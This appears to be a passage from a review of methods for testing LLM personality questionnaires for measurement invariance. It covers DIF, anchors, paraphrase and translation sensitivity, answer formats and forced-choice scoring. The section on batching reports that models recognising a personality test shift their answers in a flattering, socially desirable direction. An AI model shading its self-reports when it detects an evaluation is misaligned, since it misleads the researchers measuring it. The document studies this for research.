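With enough personas, even a small difference becomes statistically significant, so the size of the DIF has to be measured separately. The Educational Testing Service (ETS) multiplies the log odds ratio by −2.35 and treats an absolute value of 1.0 as moderate and 1.5 as large. The constructed item with a coefficient of 0.8 has an absolute value of 1.9, which is large. Moderate DIF can also fail to reach significance, as it did for three items compared by race in *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026).

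For ordinal regression, *Standardizing disease-specific quality of life measures across multiple chronic conditions* counts DIF as meaningful if the explained variation (Nagelkerke's R²) rises by more than 0.03 or the trait's coefficient changes by more than 5%. Wallin and Huang warn against applying one method's limits to another.

The most useful measure of differential item functioning in a personality score is the change in points. Suppose that respondents at some trait level have a 95% chance of answering at least 2, 75% of at least 3, 40% of at least 4 and 10% of answering 5. Their expected answer is 1 plus the sum of these chances, or 3.20. If the log odds of each chance rise by 0.8, the expected answer rises to 3.64. One such item moves the mean of a ten-item scale by only 0.04, but five of them move it by 0.22 if they all shift in the same direction.

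Testing 60 items at the 5% level would flag about three by chance even if none had DIF. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, which gives a limit of 0.0008 here. If the proportions in the Mantel–Haenszel example held, p would fall to this limit with about 200 personas per prompt.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than 0.05 × rank / 60, and flags that item and all those before it. This aims to keep the expected share of false alarms among flagged items at or below 5%. Stewart and colleagues simulated 5,000 datasets without DIF, recorded the largest test statistic in each, and flagged only items whose statistic exceeded the 95th percentile of these maxima. Simulation works well for small samples, where the usual χ² cutoffs may be inaccurate.

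### Anchor items and their circularity

All of these procedures need anchor items that measure the trait the same way in both conditions. To identify items free of DIF, the analyst has to match respondents on the trait, but the match is sound only if it uses items that are themselves free of DIF.

Wallin and Huang show with five items what a bad anchor does. All five have equal discriminations.

| Item | Actual DIF | Estimated DIF with item 5 as the anchor |
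|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.8 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.8 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.8 |
| 4 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0 |

The wrong anchor makes three sound items look faulty and the worst item look sound, and it makes the trait in the second condition look 0.8 higher than it is. The models with the right and wrong anchors predict exactly the same answers, so fit indices cannot distinguish them. *Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* (2024) describes this problem in a 13-item exam that two groups took in back-to-back sessions. Changing the anchor shifted all the item differences between the groups by the same amount, which strongly affected the tests of individual items.

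The differences between items do not depend on the anchor. In the table, item 5 is 0.8 higher than item 1 in both columns. An analyst can therefore tell that two items changed relative to each other without knowing which one changed.

Several methods choose anchors from the data. In "purification", the analyst starts with all the items, drops those that show DIF, recalculates the matching score and repeats. The method in *Assessing the effect of child’s gender on their father–mother perception* combines this with a graded response model. It re-estimates the trait after each round, allowing for the flagged items, and stops when two consecutive rounds flag the same items. *Hungarian PROMIS-29+2* uses two rounds, first without anchors and then with the items that passed as anchors. Another approach chooses the trait difference that minimizes the sum of the absolute DIF values. With equal discriminations,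 this sets the median DIF to zero, which gives the right answer in the table because three of the five items have no DIF.

These methods are all still circular, because each assumes something about how DIF is spread over the items instead of knowing which items are safe anchors. If a new prompt affects most items in the same direction, the median item is affected too. Purification can also end with an anchor set that includes items with DIF. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used a softer variant for translated prompts, which pulls the anchors' DIF toward zero instead of fixing it there.

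Researchers testing item wording in LLMs have a better option, which is to reword only some of the items, for example five out of ten, and ask each item in a fresh context. The prompts for the unchanged items are then identical in both conditions, so these items cannot have DIF, and any difference in the model's answers to them is sampling noise. This does not work when the instruction, answer format or persona changes, because that changes the prompt for every item.

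### A shift that no test can detect

When a change affects every item, it can become impossible to tell from a change in the trait. Suppose prompt B adds δᵢ to the log odds of a higher answer on item i, and that these shifts are proportional to the discriminations, so that δᵢ = aᵢc. Then

aᵢη + δᵢ = aᵢη + aᵢc = aᵢ(η + c)

The right-hand side describes a respondent whose trait is higher by c and whose items have no DIF. If all the items are forward-keyed and have equal discriminations, any shift they share has this form, so the trait estimate absorbs the whole shift and every item passes. If the discriminations differ, a shared shift leaves small remainders of δ − aᵢc, which a large study might detect.

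Reverse-keyed items break the equivalence. Say that prompt B makes a model more inclined to agree with everything, which adds β to the log odds of a higher raw rating. Before reverse scoring, the trait and the bias contribute

forward-keyed: aη + β

reverse-keyed: −aη + β

The trait can absorb the bias only if c equals both β/a for the forward-keyed items and −β/a for the reverse-keyed ones, which requires β to be zero. Any other bias must therefore appear as DIF in some items, and the choice of anchors determines which ones. The next table gives the DIF after reverse scoring, assuming a = 1, β = 0.5 and an unchanged trait.

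| Scale and anchors | Estimated change in trait | DIF, forward-keyed items | DIF, reverse-keyed items |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items forward-keyed | +0.5 | 0 | – |
| Balanced, both kinds weighted equally | 0 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Balanced, forward-keyed anchors only | +0.5 | 0 | −1.0 |
| Balanced, reverse-keyed anchors only | −0.5 | +1.0 | 0 |

An analyst who anchors on forward-keyed items would conclude that the reverse-keyed items are defective and that the model became more extraverted. Minimising the total absolute DIF does not help, because the total is the same for all solutions between the last two rows. The anchors should therefore include equal numbers of forward- and reverse-keyed items, with similar discriminations. This matters a great deal for LLMs because the models differed strongly in bias in the trait–bias decomposition by Meyer and colleagues.

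Balanced keying still doesn't detect social desirability, because social desirability shifts scores on positively and negatively keyed items in the same direction after reverse scoring. If those shifts are proportional to the items' discriminations, the answers are again the same as those of a respondent at a different trait level.

### DIF in benchmarks across languages

In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested for DIF across languages, with language models as the respondents. They had 102 models answer the 250 mathematics problems of MGSM in 11 languages, and 103 models answer 400 questions from Global MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, in seven languages. All were instruction-tuned open-weight models with fewer than 20 billion parameters.

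Dhar and colleagues fitted a Rasch model for each language, in which the log odds of a correct answer are the LLM's ability minus the item's difficulty. Difficulties from separate fits are not on the same scale, because LLMs are generally weaker in some languages. To link the scales, they anchored them on the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking varied least across languages. They then tested whether each remaining item was harder or easier than in English after linking, using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to control the false discovery rate at 5%.

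| | MGSM | Global MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Tested items with DIF, average over languages | 48.3% | 31.8% |
| Range between languages | 34–63% | 21–69% |
| Average size of the difficulty shift, in log odds | 1.14 | 1.50 |

Across both benchmarks, the average shift changes the probability of a correct answer by roughly 22 percentage points for a model whose ability matches the item's difficulty. On Global MMLU, Swahili had the highest rate of DIF and Spanish the lowest. Science and technology questions had more DIF (45.1%) than humanities questions (23.5%). Difficulty rankings nonetheless agreed better across languages in the science domains, so good agreement between rankings does not guarantee that individual items are free of DIF.

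The percentages depend on the anchors, which were selected using the same answers as the tests. MGSM had 63 anchors and 187 tested items, so if the anchors are invariant, about 36% of the whole benchmark has DIF. An item can also keep its rank when its difficulty changes. For example, the hardest item in every language stays the hardest even if translation makes it much harder. Because the correction removes whatever the anchors have in common, we cannot tell from the data whether the anchor items are harder in Swahili or the models are less able in it. An appendix to the paper describes a formal DIF test as ill-defined in this setting because language affects the models' overall performance, a problem the anchor correction solves only if the anchors are invariant.

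Dhar and colleagues tested only difficulty, because the items' discriminations barely correlated between languages (the average rank correlation was about 0.10), which left no stable anchors. This also weakens the Rasch results somewhat, because the Rasch model assumes equal discriminations, so a change in an item's discrimination may appear as a change in difficulty. Many of the 102 LLMs are probably related, which would make the standard errors too small.

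These are ability items with correct answers, so we can't infer anything about personality questionnaires from the percentages. The study shows that about 100 LLMs can serve as respondents in an item-by-item test when the statistical model for each item is simple and the shifts are large. A rating item with four thresholds would need more LLMs.

### Item shifts without matching

Several studies of LLM questionnaires compare item scores across conditions without matching on the trait. Like a difference between scale scores, a change in an item's score can come from the trait as well as from the item. If the trait rises by one unit and the loading is 0.5, an item whose score rises by 0.5 points has no DIF, while one whose score does not change has DIF of −0.5. A list of the items whose scores changed most could therefore leave out those with DIF.

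Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, for example, gave their workplace survey to simulated employees in both Lithuanian and English. Answers to the same item differed by 0.26 points on average. This average doesn't separate the effect of translating particular items from the effect of the model playing a slightly different employee in each language.

As of early December 2026, no study on arXiv appears to have tested LLM answers to personality items for DIF at matched trait levels. The closest candidate, *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, compares items between Chinese and English but does not call the shifts DIF because it does not match trait levels. *Rating the Raters* (2026) does separate item differences from overall levels, but for nine LLMs rating hate speech on ten items. After adjusting for each model's overall severity, 30 of the 90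 item-model combinations differed significantly from the human baseline.

The data for a first test may already exist. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* collected full sets of Big Five answers from the same personas under honest and "fake good" instructions. The fitted trait levels shifted in the flattering direction under the "fake good" instructions, and a DIF analysis of the same answers could show whether the items shifted by similar amounts or a few account for most of the change.

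## Changing the wording of items and instructions

Most of the evidence on wording comes from checks simpler than a DIF test, in which researchers give a model two wordings of the same questionnaire and see how much its answers change. *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality* (Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli, 2024) compared equivalent prompts and concluded that these tests are unreliable for LLMs.

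In *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 paraphrase each question and counted how often a model's answer changed. They tested GPT-3.5 and seven open models with at most 8 billion parameters. On average, the answer changed for 22.9% of BFI items and 24.5% of IPIP-NEO items. Their test, TRAIT, replaces self-descriptions with 8,000 multiple-choice questions about what to do in a concrete situation. Answers also changed for 24.5% of its Big Five questions, so realistic situations did not make the answers less sensitive to wording.

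These percentages do not show how far the scores moved. If 23% of the answers on a ten-item scale change by one point in random directions, the changes partly cancel, and the scale mean typically moves by about 0.15. If they all change in the same direction, it moves by 0.23.

### Paraphrased items

*Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, 2025; final version in the AAAI conference proceedings, March 2026) is based on over two million answers from 25 open models with 1 to 685 billion parameters. The researchers used the BFI and the Short Dark Triad, a 27-item questionnaire about manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy. A large Qwen3 model wrote 100 paraphrases of each item, and two of the researchers checked and improved them.

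The paraphrase experiment covered 23 models at temperature zero, with earlier questions and answers left in the context. For each question, Tosato and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of a model's answers over 250 runs and compared it with the standard deviation when they only shuffled the order of the original questions. Paraphrasing caused significantly more variation than shuffling in the four models with at least 50 billion parameters (p < 0.01), but not in the 19 smaller models (p = 0.24).

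Shuffling alone already moved small models' answers, so the first result does not mean that they cope well with paraphrases. The abstract reports standard deviations above 0.3 points even for models with more than 400 billion parameters. This figure describes single questions and also appears to come from shuffling. If the questions varied independently, the mean of the BFI's eight extraversion items would have a standard deviation of only about 0.11. But in a shared context, early answers can shift later ones in the same direction, so the real figure may be higher.

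The second result comes from only four models. The p-value is so low that the test probably used individual questions as its observations, which makes the result good evidence about these four models but weak evidence about large models in general. Leaving earlier answers in the context also made the four models more consistent when the questions were paraphrased, so they would have looked more sensitive to wording in fresh contexts.

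Tosato and colleagues rewrote the items to suit chatbots, changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects", for instance, but the answers varied about as much as before. Letting models reason before answering increased the variation, including in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1, which the researchers added for this experiment. In that experiment they shuffled the questions but did not reword them, so the result doesn't show whether reasoning makes models more sensitive to paraphrases.

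In *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026) report how much whole trait scores vary. They tested three older models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on ten rewordings of each of two questionnaires. They also tried two methods based on open questions, such as how the model would spend a free evening. In one, a judge model scores the answers directly. The other uses the tested model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing text.

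| Method | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50-item IPIP questionnaire | 9.6 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| 120-item IPIP-NEO | 7.0 | 5.4 | 6.5 |
| Open questions, scored by a judge model | 4.5 | 2.4 | 8.8 |
| Internal activations | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.7 |

*Standard deviation across ten versions, on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged over the Big Five*

The figures for the 50-item questionnaire amount to 0.3 to 0.4 points on a five-point scale. Qwen's neuroticism score varied most, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. The longer questionnaire has 24 items per trait instead of ten, which would reduce the variation by 35% if each rewording affected its item independently. The actual reduction was 25%, so some rewordings may have moved several items together.

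For the activation method, the model answers the open questions as a character high on the trait, as one low on it, and neutrally. Ma and colleagues average the activations for each and calculate how far the neutral average lies along the line from low to high. This position c runs from 0 to 1. A judge model rates the answers of the two characters, and the trait score is

s = s_low + c(s_high − s_low)

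If the outgoing character's answers average 90 for extraversion, the reserved character's average 10, and c is 0.4, the model scores 42.

The comparison between methods is uneven because the questionnaire items were reworded, while the methods with open questions used different questions about the same trait. Some of the rewordings also changed the meaning. The ten versions of "I have a vivid imagination" include one about daydreaming and one about thinking in images rather than words, and an imaginative person need not do either. Some of the variation in the questionnaire scores may therefore come from LLMs correctly answering a different question.

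A stable score can also be wrong, since a method that always returned 50 would have a standard deviation of zero. For Mistral's neuroticism, the two questionnaires gave 20 and 24 and the activation method gave 35, and the study has no independent evidence about which is closer to the truth. All 15 reported averages for the 50-item questionnaire are multiples of 2.5, the smallest amount by which a single ten-item score can change. Averages over ten versions would usually fall between these multiples, so the reported averages may come from only one version.

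### How much people's scores move

People react to wording too, so a human comparison is useful. In *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 60 people the Chinese BFI-2 and three rewritten versions within one day. The first rewrite described a person and asked how similar the respondent was to that person. The second asked whether a description of the respondent was accurate, and the third asked how often each statement applied. The answer labels also changed, so these are larger changes than paraphrases.

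Wang and colleagues measured agreement between the four versions with an intraclass correlation, which ranged from 0.88 to 0.93 across the five traits. The form they used ignores any shift that affects all respondents equally, so a value of 1 means that the differences between respondents are the same in every version. They then gave the same versions to four models, 100 times each.

| Model | Original | Similarity | Accuracy | Frequency |
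|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM3-6B | 3.22 | 3.07 | 2.66 | 3.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.96 | 3.61 | 3.51 | 3.82 |
| GPT-4o | 4.59 | 4.36 | 4.79 | 4.06 |
| DeepSeek | 4.70 | 4.90 | 4.76 | 4.92 |

*Average conscientiousness score, converted to the scale from 1 to 5*

ChatGLM3-6B scores higher on conscientiousness than Llama-3.1-8B with the original wording, but lower with any of the other three. The frequency version lowered GPT-4o's conscientiousness score by 0.53 points but raised its extraversion score by 0.29, so it did not shift all scores in the same direction.

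Wang and colleagues conclude that LLMs lack the consistency that people show, but they did not calculate the intraclass correlation for the models. Calculated from the four models' average scores, it is about 0.86 for conscientiousness and 0.85 for extraversion, compared with 0.92 for people on both. Four models are too few for a reliable estimate. The values are high mainly because GPT-4o and DeepSeek score far above the two small models, Llama and ChatGLM, on conscientiousness, and DeepSeek scores far above the other three on extraversion. A shift of half a point reverses the order of Llama and ChatGLM but not that of DeepSeek and Llama.

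### Reworded instructions

Rewording an item affects one answer, and such effects partly cancel across a scale. Rewording the instruction can shift all the answers in the same direction, because it accompanies every item. Lee and colleagues found inconsistent answers to 37.2% of the BFI items across three instruction templates, compared with 22.9% for paraphrased items. This may overstate the difference, since three templates give an answer more chances to change than two wordings do. If an item counts as inconsistent whenever any template changes the answer, and each of the two extra templates independently has a 22.9% chance of doing so, the expected rate is 1 − 0.771² = 41%, which is higher than the 37.2% observed.

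*The Unsampled Truth* makes a fairer comparison, using five versions of each part of the prompt. It tests 13 open-weight models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and takes its item paraphrases from Tosato and colleagues, such as "Has a lot to say" for "Is talkative". It records the probability of each of the five answers, so every prompt gives a distribution. It measures the gap between two distributions by the Wasserstein distance, which is the average number of scale points that probability has to move to turn one into the other. If one prompt always yields a 4 and another yields 4 and 5 equally often, the distance is 0.5.

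For the BFI, the average distance between the answers to two prompts with the same intended meaning ranged from 0.50 for Ministral-3-3B to 1.05 for Qwen3-0.6B. The average answer can shift by at most this distance. For example, if one prompt always yields a 3 and another yields 1 and 5 equally often, the distance is two points, but both average 3.

In most of the models, changing the instruction or the symbols that label the options changed the answers more than paraphrasing the item did. Qwen models were especially sensitive to the instruction. Llama-3.2-1B hardly reacted to some parts of the prompt, which the researchers attribute to a failure to process them rather than to robustness. Qwen3-14B was more sensitive to item wording than the smaller Qwen models, which fits the finding by Tosato and colleagues that paraphrases matter more in large models. Larger models may simply detect finer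 differences in meaning.

The researchers call the equivalence of their instructions "close to definitional", but the instructions differ in content. One asks the model to respond in a way that matches its description, which could make it follow the persona more closely. Another includes an example item about liking to spend time with others. Some of the effect may therefore come from the model responding reasonably to what each instruction asks.

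*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* tests nine newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. The researchers gave them seven questionnaires, including the 50-item IPIP questionnaire, five times each under two prompts. Prompt A begins "You are now completing the", Prompt B begins "Please complete the following", and most of the remaining text is identical. Responses from GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini changed little between the prompts, while those from some other models changed more, or changed mainly in one language. Scores on a moral questionnaire were the most sensitive to the prompt. On the Big Five questionnaire, the prompt had its largest effect on whether the models answered at all.

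The researchers ran Prompt A in April 2026 and Prompt B in late June. They acknowledge that the differences may also reflect changes the providers made to the models in between. Repeating Prompt A in June would have distinguished between the two explanations.

A second problem is that their measure of sensitivity is above zero even if the prompt has no effect, because it averages the absolute differences between runs under A and runs under B. If a score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.2, two runs of the same prompt differ by about 0.23 on average. Comparing the five repeated runs of each prompt with one another would show how much of the measured sensitivity is this ordinary variation.

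### Translation

Translating a questionnaire changes every word but is meant to preserve the meaning. Contreras cites a 2025 study by Xie and colleagues in which scores differed by 5–20% between translated versions of the same item. If these are percentages of the width of a five-point scale, the differences are 0.2 to 0.8 points.

The nine-model study gave the models every questionnaire in both Chinese and English. In Chinese, the models tended to score higher on extraversion and lower on agreeableness, emotional stability and openness. The size of the shifts varied between models, and GPT-5.4 was the most consistent. A program trained on the English answers could identify which model had produced a set of Chinese answers in up to 78% of cases, and in the reverse direction in up to 73%, compared with 11% for guessing. Much of what distinguishes the models therefore survives translation.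 But the program had answers from all seven questionnaires and used the pattern of missing answers, so it could succeed by recognising a few peculiar responses even if the trait scores were not comparable.

Missing answers also affect the scores directly. The prompt allowed a model to reply "N/A" to an item with no meaningful equivalent for an AI. Even after retries, models left 17.2% of items across all the questionnaires unanswered in English and 9.5% in Chinese. For Kimi-K2, the figures were 34.1% and 6.5%. Among the Big Five traits, emotional stability and extraversion had the most missing answers, at about a quarter of their items.

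The researchers averaged whichever items had answers, so a model's English and Chinese scores can be based on different items. Suppose a model would give the same answers in both languages, 4 to five extraversion items and 2 to the other five. If it skips three of the second group in English but answers every item in Chinese, its English score is 3.43 and its Chinese score is 3.00. The researchers' item-level analysis avoids this problem by comparing only items that the model answered in both languages.

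### Sorting a shift into its parts

All of these studies measured the stability of answers or scores. None tested measurement invariance, so a shift in their data could be a change in the trait, a change in particular items or noise. The Chinese–English data could support a first attempt at separating them, because the researchers repeated every questionnaire and published the raw answers. For each item, they fitted a model of the form

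answer = base + model + language + model × language + noise

The model term allows some LLMs to score higher on the item than others. The language term, γ, is the average shift from English to Chinese. The product term allows the shift to differ between LLMs, and the noise is the variation between repeated runs.

One more step, adjusting for the trait, would bring this closer to a DIF analysis. If the loadings are the same in both languages, the one-factor model gives the expected shift of item i as

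γᵢ = λᵢΔη + Δτᵢ

Here Δη is the change in the trait and Δτᵢ is the change in the item's intercept. Nine LLMs are too few to estimate the loadings, so the analyst must assume they are equal. Setting them all to 1 expresses the trait in scale points.

Take constructed shifts for the ten extraversion items, after reverse scoring. Nine items rise by 0.2 in Chinese. The tenth, "Am the life of the party", rises by 1.2 because the translation loses the idiom. The scale score therefore rises by 0.30. The analyst can sort this as follows:

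1. **Estimate the noise.** If an answer varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3, the average shift over nine LLMs and five runs has a standard error of 0.06. That is enough for a conclusion about these nine. For a conclusion about LLMs in general, the differences between LLMs count as well. If their average shifts on an item have a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error is 0.4/√9 = 0.13.
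2. **Estimate the change in the trait.** If most items kept their intercepts, the median shift of 0.2 is a reasonable estimate. The mean, 0.3, would include part of the translation problem.
3. **Subtract it from each item.** The tenth item has 1.0 left over, more than seven standard errors, so its intercept has almost certainly changed. The other nine have nothing left.

| Part | Effect on the items | Effect on the scale score |
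|---|---|---|
| Change in the trait | 0.2 on all ten | 0.20 |
| Change in an intercept | 1.0 on one | 0.10 |
| Noise (standard error) | 0.13 on each | 0.04 |

*The last figure assumes that the errors of different items are independent.*

A third of the apparent rise in extraversion comes from one badly translated item. The remaining 0.2 is a change in the trait only if the translation did not make all the items easier to answer in the extraverted direction. Half of the extraversion items are reverse-keyed, which allows a partial check, because a greater tendency to agree in Chinese would lower the scores on those items and raise the scores on the others.

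A new study could use the partial rewording suggested for DIF tests by keeping the instruction in English and translating only five of the ten items. The five untranslated items could then serve as safe anchors.

Neither approach tests whether the loadings are equal, because the calculation assumes that they are. Testing this requires a multi-group factor analysis, and as of early December 2026 no study on arXiv appears to have run one across paraphrases of an LLM's personality items. One reason may be that researchers such as Lin treat differences between prompt variants as a matter of reliability.

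Existing data are not well suited to this test either. Tosato and colleagues used 100 wordings of each item, but their paraphrase experiment included only 23 models, which is too few respondents for a factor model. Serapio-García and colleagues used 50 biographies per model, but they varied the instructions and kept the original wording of the items. A first test would need at least 200 personas, each answering both the original items and one fixed set of paraphrases. For a ten-item scale, that is at least 4,000 answers per run.

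## Changing the answer format

An LLM still rates a paraphrased item on the same scale, but a new answer format can change the kind of answer it gives. The two sets of answers may then not fit into one factor model, though only some format changes require a new measurement model.

| What changes | What happens to the answer | How to test invariance |
|---|---|---|
| Order or numbering of the options | Same options in other places | Recode the answers, then use the ordinary model |
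| Number of scale points | More or fewer thresholds | Compare loadings; the thresholds have no counterparts |
| Written answer or token probabilities | A whole number or an average | Use the linear model; expect different residual variances |
| Items asked singly or together | Same options, more context | Use the ordinary model, but allow correlated residuals |
| Rating or forced choice | A judgement of one statement or a comparison of several | A new model is needed |

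### Reversed and renumbered options

*R.U.Psycho?* (Schelb, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) reversed the answer options of the Beck Depression Inventory, a clinical questionnaire with 21 questions. Each question has four answers, for instance from 0 ("I do not feel sad") to 3 ("I am so sad and unhappy that I can't stand it"). In the inverted version, the worst answer came first and was numbered 0. The researchers converted the scores back so that a higher score again meant more depression. Three models answered both versions as 250 personas, each consisting only of a title and a surname.

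With the usual order, Qwen 2.5 72B scored in the normal range, GPT-4o mini in the range for mild mood disturbance, and Llama 3.1 70B in the range for moderate depression. Inverting the order lowered the scores of GPT-4o mini and Llama enough to change their severity categories, while Qwen's score rose slightly.

A lean toward later or higher-numbered options would explain the two drops. If θ is the score without any lean and b is the effect of the lean, then

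usual score = θ + b

inverted score = θ − b

Comparing scores under the usual and inverted answer orders separates trait from bias with the same arithmetic used for forward- and reverse-keyed items. If a model scores 18 with the usual order and 10 with the inverted one, its estimated trait level (θ) is 14 and its estimated bias is 4. Averaging the two scores removes the bias only if it is equally strong in both orders.

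The experiment changed the order and the numbers together, so it can't show which change affected the scores. To separate them, one new version could reverse the order while each answer keeps its number, and another could reverse only the numbers. Memorization could also affect the scores, because a model that has memorized the inventory might still answer "0" to mean that it isn't sad, which would raise its score in the inverted version. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tests for memorization by asking models which trait an item measures and which score each option earns.

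Ordinary invariance tests can detect a model's preference for options at one end of the list if the Big Five questionnaire has balanced keying. A preference for the last option looks like agreement when the options run from "disagree" to "agree", and like disagreement when the order is reversed. Reversing the options therefore shifts the intercepts of forward- and reverse-keyed items in opposite directions. Meyer and colleagues also included reversed options among their ten prompting conditions, and the link between keying and consistency held in all ten.

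Changing the number of scale points is harder to handle because a five-point item has four thresholds and a seven-point item has six, so the analyst can't set them equal one by one. The loadings are still comparable, because both versions divide up the same underlying tendency to agree. Rescaling the scores to a common range can mislead. For example, a model that usually picks the second-highest option gets a 4 on the five-point scale and a 6 on the seven-point scale, which converts to 1 + (6 − 1) × 4/6 = 4.33. The converted score is a third of a point higher even though the response pattern is the same.

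### Written answers and token probabilities

A researcher can record either the answer a model writes or the probability it assigns to each option. Suppose the probabilities of the answers 1 to 5 are 5%, 10%, 15%, 45% and 25%. The most probable answer is 4, and the expected answer is 3.75. If a new prompt moves 11 percentage points from 4 to 5, the most probable answer becomes 5, but the expected answer rises by only 0.11. A study that records only the most probable answer can therefore overstate a small change, or miss a larger one that doesn't change which answer is most probable.

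If a model samples at a temperature of 1 and always starts its reply with the number, the average of many written answers approaches the expected answer. The two methods give different results when the model writes something else first or declines to answer, because the researcher sees only the probability that remains on the listed options. Schelb and colleagues used written answers because earlier research had found that first-token probabilities often don't match what a model goes on to write. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2026) also found in *Survey Response Generation* that the method of obtaining an answer significantly affected simulated survey responses.

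Written answers bring their own problems because someone has to match the free text to the options. In Schelb and colleagues' tests of prompt wording, 2.0% of replies to a plain instruction matched no option, compared with 1.2% when the prompt required a structured data format. No model refused to answer in the structured format.

To compare the two methods, an analyst can average many written answers and fit a linear factor model to these averages and the expected answers together. The loadings and intercepts should match. Strict invariance will probably fail because it also requires equal residual variances, and expected answers contain no sampling noise.

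### Several items in one prompt

Asking several items in one prompt does not change the answer scale, but it gives the model more information about the task. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues studied this in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*. They split a 100-item Big Five questionnaire into batches, presented each batch in a fresh context and repeated every condition 30 times.

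| GPT-4's score | 1 item per prompt | 20 items per prompt | Change in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

All five traits moved in the flattering direction. Going from one item to ten shifted scores the same way in all eight models tested, by an average of 0.12 points for Llama 2 up to 0.71 for GPT-4. Llama 3 (0.67) shifted much more than Llama 2, and Claude 3 Opus (0.41) shifted more than the smaller Claude 3 Haiku (0.22). Paraphrasing the items, shuffling them and changing the temperature made little difference.

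Salecha and colleagues attribute the shift to models recognising a personality test. Given five random items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified the source as a personality survey more than 90% of the time, compared with 55% for PaLM 2 and 45% for GPT-3.5. When the researchers gave GPT-4 a single item per prompt but told it that it was completing a Big Five survey, its scores shifted about as much as they did with five items at once. This is good evidence that recognition can cause the shift, though other effects of a longer prompt might contribute.

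The shift was 0.76 points with only forward-keyed items, but shrank to 0.37 when the researchers rewrote every item as reverse-keyed, usually by adding a negation. A growing tendency to agree can't easily explain this gap, because the shift on the standard questionnaire, which mixes the two kinds, should then have fallen between these values, but it was 0.81. Perhaps the models responded less strongly to the negated sentences, or denying those sentences was less flattering.

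These results are old. The paper dates its experiments to August–December 2023, although the Claude 3 models it names carry dates from February 2024. Later work covers related questions but does not repeat the batch experiment on current models. *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* studies the same bias in another kind of questionnaire. Tosato and colleagues found that keeping the conversation history can make answers much more variable, mainly in small models.

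A batch effect could reflect a change in the trait or in how the items work. Changing the batch size gives every item a new context, so none is a safe anchor, but differences in the items' desirability offer another way to check. On a scale from 1 to 9, "Avoid contacts with others" is rated 2.17 for desirability and "Don't talk a lot" is rated 4.98. Both are reverse-keyed extraversion items. If larger batches made the model more extraverted, both items should shift in proportion to their loadings. If larger batches instead made its answers more socially desirable, the first item should shift much more than its loading predicts, because only the first is unflattering.

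### Why raw forced-choice scores have a fixed total

A forced-choice questionnaire is meant to prevent such flattery by offering statements that sound equally good. *A Forced-Choice Neural Cognitive Diagnostic Model of Personality Testing* (2025) lists the common formats, in which respondents pick the statement that fits best, rank all the statements, or choose the ones that fit most and least. A model that could rate itself 7 out of 7 on both kindness and diligence on a rating scale has to put one above the other here.

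But the simplest way to score these choices loses information. Suppose a block has one statement each about agreeableness, conscientiousness and extraversion, and the scorer gives +1 for first place, 0 for second and −1 for third. For ratings, assume a seven-point scale with intercepts of 4 and loadings of 1.

| | Trait levels | Expected ratings | Forced-choice scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona A | 2, 1, 0 | 6, 5, 4 | +1, 0, −1 |
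| Persona B | 0, −1, −2 | 4, 3, 2 | +1, 0, −1 |

Persona A is two units higher on every trait, yet the forced-choice scores are identical. These scores add up to zero for every persona, so they can show that a persona is more agreeable than extraverted, but not that it is more agreeable than another persona. Psychologists call such scores ipsative.

A fixed total also distorts correlations, because a higher score on one trait means lower scores on others. For k traits whose scores have the same variance, the average correlation between scores must be −1/(k − 1), or −0.25 for the Big Five, even if the traits are positively related. A factor analysis of raw forced-choice scores would therefore partly reflect the scoring rule, and an invariance test on them would be hard to interpret.

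### What raw scores showed for six models

Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding LLM Personality Measurement*, compared forced-choice and rating versions of the 120-item IPIP-NEO in six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. For the forced-choice version, they grouped items from different traits into blocks of three, with desirability ratings no more than two points apart on a ten-point scale. They built five such tests with different groupings, and each model ranked the items in every block in all six presentation orders. For the rating version, each model answered one item at a time on a seven-point scale, ten times over. Both prompts asked how well the statements matched the model's nature as an AI.

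| Model | Forced-choice consistency | Rating consistency | Gap between forward- and reverse-keyed ratings, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.824 | 0.333 | 4.7 |
| GLM-4-9B | 0.784 | 0.853 | 1.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.858 | 0.777 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o | 0.923 | 0.733 | 1.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.901 | 0.668 | 2.3 |
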